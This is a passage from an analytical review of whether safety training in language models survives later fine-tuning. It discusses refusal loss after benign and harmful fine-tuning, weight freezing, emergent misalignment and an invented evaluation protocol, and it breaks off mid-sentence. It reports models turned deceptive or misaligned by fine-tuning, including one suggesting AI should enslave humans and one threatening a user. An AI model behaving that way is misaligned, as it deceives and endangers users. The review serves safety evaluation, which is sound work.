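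These measurements may have a simpler explanation. Refusals resemble one another more than answers to science questions do, often down to the opening words, so their gradients point in more similar directions. The 11.2-fold rise may also be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause, because gradients toward a refusal are tiny while the model is nearly certain to refuse and grow as refusal becomes unlikely.

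### Where the model chooses between refusing and complying

To see what happens inside the network, Guo and colleagues converted the activations after each layer $\ell$ into scores for the next token. They then subtracted the best score $z_\ell$ in a set of compliant openings $C$ from the best in a set of refusal openings $R$:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t\in R} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t\in C} z_\ell(t).$$

In the safety-trained model, the refusal score rose above the compliance score near the output. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and stayed above it. This suggests that the model kept its tendency to refuse but gained a stronger tendency to comply.

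They also copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, and they conclude from this that the final layer controls the choice. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because after the final layer the model only rescales the activations and converts them into scores, so copying them almost amounts to copying the other model's next word. Copying at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it means that later layers in the fine-tuned model could still turn a refusal into compliance.

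Another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located the change at a much earlier layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained the model on harmful examples with LoRA, then copied one layer's activations from the original model throughout the prompt and the answer. This restored refusals when the copied layer was at about the middle of the network or later. They used different training data and copied activations at many more positions than Guo and colleagues did, so both results can be right, but which layer appears to control refusal evidently depends on the method used to find it.

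### Sample selection and recovery

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples in the harmless data caused the damage. Earlier researchers had ranked harmless examples by how far their gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues used two of these rankings to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and compared them with 100 random ones.

| Llama version | Random | Least conflict, first ranking | Least conflict, second ranking |
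|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict lowered the ASR in five of the six comparisons, but the rate never fell below 52%. Filtering out conflicting examples or gradients may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved if used alone.

Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after training on 100 instructions, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. As with any recovery test, the examples may have revived old refusals or taught new ones. The models mostly kept their general skills, though one Llama model lost 10.6 points on yes-or-no reading questions. The paper reports no test of over-refusal.

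Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without further training, by starting each answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry". The attack success rate (ASR) dropped from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. But a refusal is also the most likely way to continue an apology, and a model that never had safety training might continue it the same way. They did not check this by giving the base model the same opening.

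Knowledge of what is harmful can also come from pretraining. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a model's activations. It ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 95 to 98% of the time in aligned models, and 91 to 94% of the time in three base models without safety training. If a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, that is only weak evidence that its safety training survived.

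### Few directions, shared with other skills

Guo and colleagues find that refusals depend on only a few directions, and Ponkshe and colleagues find no directions reserved for safety. These results are compatible because a behaviour can depend on a single direction that other skills also use.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, illustrates this. Let the safety loss be $50a^2$ and the maths loss $(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2$. Safety depends on $a$ alone, so its Fisher information is as concentrated as it can be. Training on maths moves both weights to 1, which lowers the maths loss from 2 to 0 and raises the safety loss from 0 to 50. If the provider freezes $a$, the safety loss stays at 0 but the maths loss only falls to 1, so the customer loses half of the improvement. If the maths loss were just $(b-1)^2$, freezing $a$ would not limit the improvement at all. Safety is equally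 concentrated in both cases, so one also has to measure how much learning the new skill depends on moving the weights in the same direction.

The two studies also examine different directions. Ponkshe and colleagues used the directions in which post-training had moved the weights most, while Fisher information identifies the directions to which refusals are most sensitive. These can differ because the size of a change in the weights doesn't determine its effect on refusals. Repeating their projection experiment with the Fisher directions would test the claim of separability where it is most plausible. The uneven results of elastic weight consolidation, which relies on Fisher information, suggest that safety and new skills would still share some directions.

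The refusal direction in activations is also consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings. As they point out, it shows that one can control refusal at a particular layer of a particular model. Locking weights to preserve safety, however, requires directions that concern only safety and still matter after further training.

### What linear methods can miss

Ponkshe and colleagues limit their claim to linear subspaces, and they changed "not distinct" in an earlier title to "not linearly distinct". The limit matters because linear methods can miss a real difference. Suppose each prompt gives two activation values, with harmless prompts on a circle of radius 1 and harmful ones on a circle of radius 2 around the same centre. The two averages are identical, so subtracting one from the other gives no direction. Both sets span the same plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, even though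 distance from the centre separates the sets perfectly.

Overlap scores can also miss a small linear difference. Suppose two updates each span 100 perpendicular directions and share 99 of them. Their overlap is 0.99, but the one direction they don't share could still account for all the refusals. Arditi and colleagues' results suggest that refusal may depend on a single direction, so an average over many directions is a poor way to find it.

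### Frozen weights and lost refusals

Freezing the weights responsible for safety may not preserve safe behaviour, even if those weights are correctly identified. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca examples. After fine-tuning on 100 examples with no weights frozen, the model answered 94% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. Freezing 67% of the weights lowered this only to 89%. Freezing clearly helped only in the ten-example run, where it lowered the rate from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways around the old safety mechanism.

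In six models, Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the depth at which copied activations had restored refusals, then trained the remaining layers on 100 harmful examples. The models originally refused at least 91% of harmful requests, but after this training they refused at most 3%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the damage moved to later layers, and copied activations now restored refusals at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. Freezing did help when only a small share of the training data was harmful. With 5% harmful data, the Llama model with frozen layers still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests, but with 15% it refused only 8 to 14%.

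These results may partly explain why reports on freezing conflict, since protection that works against mild training can fail against stronger training. They can't fully explain the conflict, because Wei and colleagues' method failed on everyday instructions, and others report success on the same kind of data.

Projection has a further weakness if researchers choose the subspace once, before training. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that an update can start outside the safety subspace and bend into it. If $g$ is the new task's gradient at the start and $\nabla g$ the matrix of its derivatives, the weights after a short training time $t$ have moved by about

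$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g.$$

The first term can lie outside the safety subspace even when the second does not. For example, suppose safety depends only on the weight $a$, and the new task's loss is $-b - ab$. At $a = b = 0$, training changes only $b$. Once $b$ is positive, raising $a$ also lowers the loss, so training starts to change $a$ as well.

Under the paper's assumptions, movement into the subspace grows at least as fast as $t^2$, and damage to safety at least as fast as $t^4$, where $t$ is training time. Doubling the training time early on therefore multiplies the minimum damage by 16. Projecting every update would prevent the damage in the two-weight example, but it may not in a real network, because the sensitive directions change during training. The main experiments support the premise that safety is sensitive along few directions, but they do not measure the fourth-power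 growth.

Springer and colleagues also tried to predict harm from the weights, by measuring how much an update overlaps with the sensitive directions. This score separated most of the harmless datasets from the damaging ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. A provider could use such a score to decide which customers' models to examine first, but a low score would not justify skipping the examination.

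Even a LoRA adapter that removes all refusals leaves the model's safety weights unchanged, so a developer's report that an update did not alter those weights does not show that the model still refuses harmful requests. Nor does a change in the weights show that safety training was lost, because a network can produce the same refusals with different weights. Evaluators therefore need to test the finished model on harmful and harmless requests, with any adapter switched on, regardless of which weights the developer froze during training.

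## Whether safety is a task in the continual-learning sense

To choose those requests, an evaluator first has to decide what the "safety task" is. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, define a task in continual learning by three things:

$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \{\,p(X),\; p(Y \mid X),\; \tau\,\}.$$

Here $p(X)$ is the distribution of inputs, $p(Y \mid X)$ gives the right answers to them, and $\tau$ is the task's label. Recognising scrambled digits fits this definition well. Safety would need its own inputs and fixed right answers to fit it. The comparison with forgetting usually also assumes that the new data have no bearing on the old task, that an average score is enough, and that any damage stays within the old task. There are hard cases for both requirements and all three assumptions.

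### Inputs of its own

In the digit experiment, each scrambled image belongs to one task, but a language model has to decide how careful to be with every request, even though the great majority need no special care. Safety training can cover only a sample of these requests. If a model does something harmful after later training, that training may have damaged what it had learned, or the safety training may never have taught it what to do in that situation. Plaut's agents were careless with tools before he trained them, so a low score afterwards would not have been a sign of forgetting.

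Forgetting is harder to measure when the later training itself creates the new situation. Suppose a developer trains a chat model that cannot send email to use an email account, and in 30% of test tasks it now forwards private messages to strangers. The earlier checkpoint forwarded none, so the score matrix records a loss of 30 points, although the model never had a habit of protecting private messages. The "before" cell should be blank instead of zero. Comparing the model with a copy that received the email training but not the safety training would show whether the safety training had made any difference.

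Continual-learning researchers can fairly reply that their field no longer assumes separate inputs. Domain-incremental learning already covers cases where the kind of input changes but the possible answers stay the same. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes an agent that gets no task labels, no signal when a task ends and no resets. The agent may still receive instructions, but it has to work out from experience which situation it is in. This is much closer to what safety requires, but it is mostly an aspiration, since Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent meets all ten of their desiderata.

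Even without task boundaries, an evaluator still needs to separate forgetting from poor generalisation. One way is to sort the test requests into kinds that the safety data covered and kinds that it did not, then score both groups before and after the later training. If refusals go from 98% to 96% on covered kinds and from 60% to 58% on the others, most of the failures existed before the later training, which points to poor generalisation. Outside researchers rarely know what a developer's safety data covered, so they may have to do the safety training themselves, as Alssum and colleagues did.

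### Right answers that change

The correct label for a picture of a 7 is the same wherever a classifier is used, but the correct response to a safety-related request can depend on the deployment. Whether a model should state the maximum dose of a drug depends on whether it is deployed in a hospital or on a homework site, and the rule may change next year. How harmful an answer is also depends on the model's capabilities. *TamperBench* (2026), which measures how harmful models become after hostile fine-tuning, found that instruction-tuned Llama models scored as more harmful than their base versions despite similar refusal rates, apparently because they gave better answers to harmful requests.

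Persistence can therefore be a fault. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) studied models as content moderators, deciding whether to remove or allow messages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct first judged 500 health claims and 500 examples from a hate-speech dataset without any policy. The researchers then put a more permissive or a stricter policy in the system prompt and had the models judge the items again. Alignment inertia is the share of first decisions that conflicted with the policy and stayed the same.

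Their most striking figure, an inertia of 89.8% for Llama's decisions on health claims under the strict policy, overstates the problem. They counted every claim that Llama had first allowed as a conflict, but some of those claims were true, and by the paper's own labels the strict policy still allows true claims. The breakdown by type is more useful because, in each row below, the new policy did require the model to change its decision.

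| Items and first decision | New policy | Llama changed | Mistral changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False health claims, allowed | Strict | 17.2% | 82.9% |
| Partly true health claims, allowed | Strict | 16.1% | 63.6% |
| Partly true health claims, removed | Permissive | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Offensive messages, removed | Permissive | 67.0% | 81.8% |

Llama left up about five in six of the false claims it had first allowed, even though the policy required it to remove anything doubtful. The cause may be that it lacked the knowledge to identify them as false, rather than a habit left over from training. Either way, Llama did not follow the platform's moderation policy, and a test that rewards only unchanged behaviour would still give it a high score.

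Counting changed decisions can also mislead in the other direction. Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on 1,500 examples labelled by the strict hate-speech policy. The share of decisions it changed fell from 48.0% with the prompt alone to 21.3%, which they describe as greater resistance. But the rates for each type of message imply that 99 of the 127 messages were neither hateful nor offensive, so the policy would leave them up. Llama wrongly removed 37 of these with the prompt alone and 5 after fine-tuning. Its agreement with the policy's labels across all 127 messages rose from 68% to 91%.

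Meinert and colleagues warn against confusing stability with immutability. They count a change against stability only if it harms an ability that is still useful or may be needed again. Continual learning can therefore accommodate rules that change, but its tests seldom include them. They note that even CLEAR, a replay method with unusually direct evidence of both stability and plasticity, has not been tested on whether it can revise behaviour that has become wrong. A safety test should score answers against the rules now in force. It can then measure stability on requests for which the rule is unchanged, and plasticity on requests for which the developer has loosened or tightened it.

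### New data that contradict the old

Poisoned fine-tuning is more like swapping the labels on the old digits than like learning new ones, because it trains the model to answer requests that safety training taught it to refuse. Kessler and colleagues call this kind of conflict interference and distinguish it from forgetting. In their demonstration, each image contains two digits. The first task is to name the top-left digit and the second is to name the bottom-right one, so the images are the same in both tasks but the correct answers differ. A network with a single output lost almost all of its performance on the first task, even when trained with elastic weight consolidation or GEM, but a network with a separate output for each task learned both.

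*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) derives when such a loss is avoidable. If only the last layer of a network is trained, using squared error, the curvature estimate of forgetting that Ung and colleagues used becomes exact. The network can then learn the new task without getting worse at the old one if the changes it needs lie in directions that the old inputs never use. If both tasks use a direction and require different values there, no single set of weights is right for both.

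Suppose the training data contain the same harmful request ten times, nine times with a refusal and once with a harmful answer, and nothing in the prompt tells the cases apart. The loss is lowest when the model gives the harmful answer 10% of the time. Replaying more refusals would lower that share but could not bring it to zero while the harmful example remained. Alssum and colleagues attributed A-GEM's weaker results on poisoned data to a conflict of this kind.

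Separate outputs solve the problem for digits because both tasks are worth keeping, but a provider does not want to keep a harmful way of answering alongside the safe one. The stability–plasticity trade-off also changes meaning, because a model loses nothing useful by failing to learn the poisoned examples. The score for the new skill should therefore cover only the harmless part of the customer's data.

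Benign fine-tuning is the best case for the premise, because no example contradicts a refusal, but the conflict may remain. In Störk's analysis, tasks are separate if they activate different features, not merely if their inputs differ. A question about baking and a question about explosives may share many features, such as those for "the user wants instructions", so training a model strongly to answer the first could also make it more likely to answer the second. Activation measurements in *DataShield* (2026) fit this account. After benign fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable, but the models' tendency to comply with harmful requests had increased.

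The same seems to hold after harmful training. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, trained classifiers to distinguish 300 harmful requests from 300 benign ones using the activations of three code models. Even after harmful fine-tuning, when the models overwhelmingly complied, the classifiers for late layers ranked a random harmful request above a random benign one more than 97% of the time. So the models still had the information but had learned to respond to it differently. This information need not come from safety training, though, as Lee and colleagues' results for base models showed.

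An evaluator can measure how much of the damage comes from the content of the new answers by training a matched copy of the model on the same prompts with safe answers. If refusals fall equally in both copies, the harmful content was not responsible. If they fall only in the copy trained on harmful answers, that copy learned from the data to give such answers, so "forgetting" is the wrong word for the change.

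### Averages and worst cases

For a digit classifier, one error counts about as much as another. For safety, one way of phrasing a request that reliably gets instructions for a weapon can matter more than a thousand correct refusals, because users can share it. They can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time independently of the others, someone who tries 50 times has a chance of

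$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

of getting at least one harmful answer.

There is limited direct evidence that later training weakens resistance to adversarial prompts while leaving plain refusals intact, though this is plausible. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) fine-tuned a model on data from several fields and attacked it with automated searches for prompts that get past refusals. Models trained on legal, cybersecurity or harmful data became more vulnerable than the original. The study also compared direct requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Success rates fluctuated after fine-tuning, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of attack. These results are a good reason to test both kinds of prompt, but they do not establish that resistance to one kind falls while resistance to the other holds.

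There is clearer evidence that a refusal rate can miss changes in the remaining answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini on requests from five categories. The models still refused most requests, but some of their answers were more toxic than before fine-tuning. The version trained on Dolly produced a threat to kill the user for voting, while the original model produced no such threat.

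*TamperBench* reports average and worst-case harmfulness separately, and the two can suggest different conclusions. Across malicious fine-tuning attacks, Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 for its base version. The worst-case differences were modest. An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so the lower average alone does not show that post-training made the model harder to corrupt. When a worst-case score is low, evaluators also need to check the model's ability. The TAR defence lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on a hard set of exam questions from about 0.45 to about 0.18.

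Continual learning does not require averaging scores. The score matrix can have a column for each category of harm and each type of attack, and an evaluator can report the worst column. The worst score is noisier than the average, however. On a test the size of Qi and colleagues', with 30 requests in each of 11 categories, a model with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 5% in every category would have about an even chance of showing an ASR of 13% or more in at least one. An evaluator should therefore identify the worst category with one set of requests and measure it again with fresh ones.

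### Narrow training with broad effects

In the digit experiment, forgetting only lowers accuracy on old digits. Jan Betley and colleagues found a case in which narrow training changed a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as proposing that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model.

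*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that make ordinary forgetting an unlikely explanation. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The teaching dataset had the same answers as the original insecure-code dataset and differed only in the user's request. If any further training on code weakened good conduct, all three datasets should have done so.

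In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on subtly or obviously wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and got broad misalignment each time. As another control, they repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and so had none to forget. Before fine-tuning, this version scored 7% for misalignment, all in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on the bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version.

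Wang and colleagues also found directions in GPT-4o's activations that became stronger after training on bad advice. The most influential one responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The team suggests that models learn many such characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the change as an acquired disposition, because general abilities stay intact. The idea of a single evil character may be too simple, since *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that prompting a model to be evil produces a different pattern of behaviour from fine-tuning it.

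### Whether emergent misalignment is erosion after all

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) makes the strongest case for the other side. It compares the base, instruction-tuned and insecure-code versions of a Qwen coding model. When asked to make a wish, the instruction-tuned version gave a very low probability to answering that it wished it could kill dangerous humans. The base and insecure-code versions gave that answer similar, much higher probabilities. Giordani concludes that the bad behaviour predates the model's alignment and returns as training on insecure code erodes that alignment.

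He could also answer Wang and colleagues' control. Their model had no safety training, but its other post-training may have been enough to suppress the base model's worst behavior. On that view, the bad advice eroded the model's general training as an assistant.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) tested the resemblance to the pretrained model on many more questions. It scored misaligned and pretrained models on 320 questions about harm and 1,414 ordinary user questions. Typical scores differed significantly from those of the pretrained models for all seven misaligned models on the harm questions and for three of five on the ordinary ones. Scores on individual questions correlated with the pretrained model's at about 0.3 on average, which corresponds to roughly 9% of the variation. So the pretrained model has some influence on which questions get misaligned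 answers, but the fine-tuned models have not simply reverted to it.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) goes further than Giordani and classes emergent misalignment as catastrophic forgetting, arguing that fine-tuning should preserve a model's existing abilities. That works if "forgetting" means any unwanted change, but then the word no longer identifies a cause. Erosion also does not explain why fine-tuning on identical code does damage in one context and none in another. Giordani's own measurements show that training on the two versions moves the weights in different and often opposing directions, which suggests that the model learns something specific from each.

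Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of it from the insecure-code model with 35 training steps on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%. As with the quick recovery of refusals, this does not show whether the good behaviour had survived or the model relearned it.

### What a broader test finds

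Researchers have usually measured emergent misalignment with a few open questions and a single score. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, among them deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and left out test items from the same field as the training data. For a behaviour with rate $r_b$ in the original model $M$ and the fine-tuned model $M'$, their measure is

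$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)},$$

the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that fine-tuning used up. If a model deceives in 60% of cases and fine-tuning raises this to 80%, the shift is 0.5.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since it also dropped 6.7 points on tests of skill. Qwen's small shift may reflect its unusual architecture, much of which LoRA left unchanged. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained matched controls on the same prompts with good answers. The shift in these controls was close to zero, so the harm here came almost entirely from the content of the answers rather than from further training itself.

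Refusal rates hardly changed. Averaged over the datasets, Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate rose by 2.5 points while its misbehaviour rose by 0.220, so a test that counted only refusals might have recorded a slight improvement. The usual single score also missed much of the change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on wrong maths answers produced an average score of 0.00 across models on the eight standard questions, but a shift of 0.31 in deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

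The deception figures should be read with some care, because a model can also give a false answer out of ignorance. But the broader result holds across several behaviours and models, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that safety is one old task and all the damage appears in its column.

### The five premises and the test

| Premise | Does it hold? | What a test must change where it fails |
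|---|---|---|
| Safety has its own inputs | No, though task-free continual learning does not need it to | Score the same situations before and after later training, and separate those the safety data covered from those they did not |
| The right answers are fixed | Only where the rules and the model's abilities have not changed | Score against current rules, and report changed and unchanged rules separately |
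| New data have no bearing on safety | No for poisoned data; doubtful for everyday instructions | Train a matched control on the same prompts with safe answers, and count only harmless material as a new skill |
| An average score is enough | No | Add adversarial prompts and report the worst category, measured again on fresh requests |
| Damage stays within the old task | Not when the new data teach bad conduct, even in a narrow field | Test conduct outside the field of the new data, and include a copy that never had safety training |

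## A test of whether safety training persists, step by step

An evaluator can meet most of these requirements in one experiment, as long as they make some of the decisions before seeing the results. Suppose a company has trained a chat model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests and now wants to let business customers fine-tune it. All figures for this company are invented.

### A claim that could fail

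The claim "our safety training is robust" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify who trains the model afterwards, on what data, or how much damage would count against it. The company therefore commits to a narrower claim, which covers customers fine-tuning the model on harmless data through the company's service, without replay of safety examples. At the end of every stage of that training, in every run, the model should give harmful answers to at most 3% of harmful requests overall and at most 10% in any one category. It should also refuse at most 10% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

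The company switches off its filter for the test. The claim doesn't cover people who set out to remove the refusals, so releasing the weights would require a different claim and a different test.

### Two models that differ only in safety training

To calculate a persistence share, the company makes two copies of the same instruction-tuned checkpoint. One gets safety training, and the other gets the same number of updates on harmless examples. Both then go through identical later stages. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) uses the same logic to compare small models that differ only in the last part of their pretraining. Because their post-training was identical, the paper attributes a remaining gap in ability to pretraining.

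Training a comparison model without safety training can take more than skipping a stage, because the safety examples may be mixed in with other data and have to be found and removed. According to *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), the developers of the open model Apertus 1.5 mixed about 16,000 refusal-style examples into 3.7 million text conversations, or 0.4% of the total. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes removing such examples from a general instruction dataset by deleting every row derived from a known safety dataset and every reply that opened with a refusal.

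A base model is a poor substitute for the comparison model because it needs example answers in the prompt to pick up the format, and those examples would influence how safely it behaves. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared safety only between pairs of instruction-tuned models.

The company also has to confirm that its safety training worked, and the training log is not enough. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Portuguese-language model, describes three failed attempts to teach refusals with direct preference optimisation. In one, the model learned to rank the better answer in each training pair higher almost every time, but when it wrote freely, it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. In the invented example, the safety-trained model starts with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% and the comparison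 model with 62%, so safety training produced a large gain that later training could erase.

Outside researchers who have only a finished model can't build this comparison, but they can use another control. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on everyday questions, once with human-written answers and once with the model's own answers. The model's own answers did much less damage, and with one of the two question sets the model became safer at first. The mechanics of fine-tuning, such as LoRA and reduced numerical precision, therefore explain little of the harm. The control doesn't show what about the human-written answers causes the damage. The model had little to learn from its own answers, so its weights may simply have changed less.

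### Later stages that teach something

The company chooses three training stages of 600 updates each: answering customers' emails, answering pharmacy questions and writing Python code. The pharmacy questions are harmless but close to dangerous topics. After each stage, the company scores the model on the new skill.

| Stage | Skill before | After, safety-trained model | After, comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
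| Customer emails | 55% | 78% | 79% |
| Pharmacy questions | 52% | 71% | 72% |
| Python code | 30% | 47% | 48% |

These figures are averages. In one run, the code score at first rose only to 31% because the learning rate was too low. That model's ASR was 1.1%, which would have looked like excellent persistence. The company repeated the stage with the correct learning rate.

All three stages use supervised fine-tuning, since the service offers nothing else. A developer testing its own next update should include whatever training methods that update will use. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compares harmfulness before and after training for a range of models and tasks. Supervised fine-tuning raised harmfulness significantly, but reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers left it almost unchanged. A test that used only this kind of reinforcement learning could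 therefore miss damage that supervised fine-tuning would do. The result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is harmless, because a statistical test that finds no significant change may have been too weak to detect one.

### Measuring soon after each switch

Researchers usually test a model at the end of each training stage. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, instead tested image classifiers after every weight update. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply when a new task began, then partly recovered, even though training still included examples from the old tasks. De Lange and colleagues named this temporary loss the stability gap.

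To measure it, they took the lowest accuracy on each old task since the network had learned it and averaged these minimums over the old tasks:

$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\,\min_{n > t_i} A_i(n).$$

Here $A_i(n)$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after update $n$, and $t_i$ is the update at which training on task $i$ ended. On Split MNIST, with roughly 500 updates per task, the result depended heavily on how often accuracy was measured.

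| Updates between tests | Average lowest accuracy on old tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% |
| 10 | 77.4% |
| 100 | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 91.3% |

Testing five times per task would still have missed the drop in accuracy. On a harder sequence of photographs, accuracy on every old task fell to zero at some point. The drop was larger when tasks differed more. Rotating digits by 80 degrees between tasks instead of 10 reduced final average accuracy by 6.6 points, but it reduced the lowest accuracy on old tasks by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

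Replay cannot prevent the first part of the fall, because at the start of a new task the network still answers the stored examples correctly. Their gradient is close to zero, so the new data almost entirely determine the first updates. Once the network's answers to the stored examples get worse, those examples produce a larger gradient and the network relearns them. Elastic weight consolidation has the same weakness, because its penalty is zero until the weights move. The gap remained even when De Lange and colleagues stored every old example.

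These numbers come from image classifiers, and refusals may behave differently. A temporary loss matters only if somebody uses the model before it recovers, but this can easily happen. A customer may stop training early, and a company that updates a model continuously may deploy it during the loss. When Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it saved the final checkpoint and two earlier ones, and they could query all three. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open models under hostile fine-tuning, now measures safety and ability throughout the training run instead of only before and after.

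The invented company tests the safety-trained model after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400 updates of each stage, and again at the end. To save money, it uses 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests for the nine early tests. Small samples exaggerate the worst result. On Split MNIST, the largest fall within 100 consecutive tests was 20.8 points with the full test set, 21.2 with 1,000 images per task and 27.8 with 100. The company therefore repeats its worst early test with the full set of requests. The ASR 20 updates into the pharmacy stage is 17% on the small set and 14% on the full one.

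### Scoring the same prompts one by one

The full set has 1,000 harmful requests, 100 in each of ten categories, and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. A judge labels each response as a refusal, a harmful answer, a harmless answer or unusable text. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, add two precautions for models that write out their reasoning. They judge the visible reasoning separately from the answer, since a model can give harmful help in its reasoning and refuse in its answer. They also report how often the model produced a final answer, because reaching the length limit before answering is not a refusal.

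The company keeps the result for each prompt as well as the total. Harmon and colleagues did this for almost 30 pairs of language models, each a model before and after further training. They define forgetting, $F$, as the share of test items that went from right to wrong, and backward transfer, $BT$, as the share that went from wrong to right. The change in average accuracy is $BT - F$, so large losses and gains can cancel out. For one reasoning model, OpenThinker3, they estimate that 8.7% of items on safety and truthfulness were lost and 7.5% gained, so the average fell by only about a point. These items were multiple-choice questions on topics such as ethics and common falsehoods, so the result doesn't measure refusals.

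The same can happen to an ASR. In one of the company's runs, it is 6.0% after both the pharmacy stage and the code stage.

| | Harmful answer after code | No harmful answer after code |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer after pharmacy | 15 | 45 |
| No harmful answer after pharmacy | 45 | 895 |

The model's behaviour changed on 90 prompts although the ASR stayed the same. Of the 45 prompts that newly produce harmful answers, 30 are requests for malware. The model became safer on other subjects but much less safe on malware, which a programmer's customers might well ask about.

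Some reversals are noise. On a multiple-choice test, a model may guess correctly before training and wrongly afterwards without having lost anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model which doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among the $k$ options, and independently each time. The expected share of chance losses is then

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-\bar{a}_{\text{post}}\bigr),$$

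where $\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after. The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before training. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and 10% of the items turn from right to wrong. Chance accounts for 0.2 / 3 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, but its formula gives 8%.) If a model tends to repeat the same guess, the formula subtracts too much.

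Free answers have no fixed number of options, but they vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. If a prompt gets a harmful answer with probability $p$, an unchanged model will answer it safely on one test and harmfully on the next with probability $p(1-p)$. The company estimates this noise by testing the pharmacy checkpoint twice. Twelve prompts change in each direction, far fewer than the 45 that changed during the code stage.

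### How many prompts

Small rises in a low ASR are easy to miss. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise from 1% to 3%. It wants to find such a rise 80% of the time and to raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With different prompts at the two checkpoints, each needs

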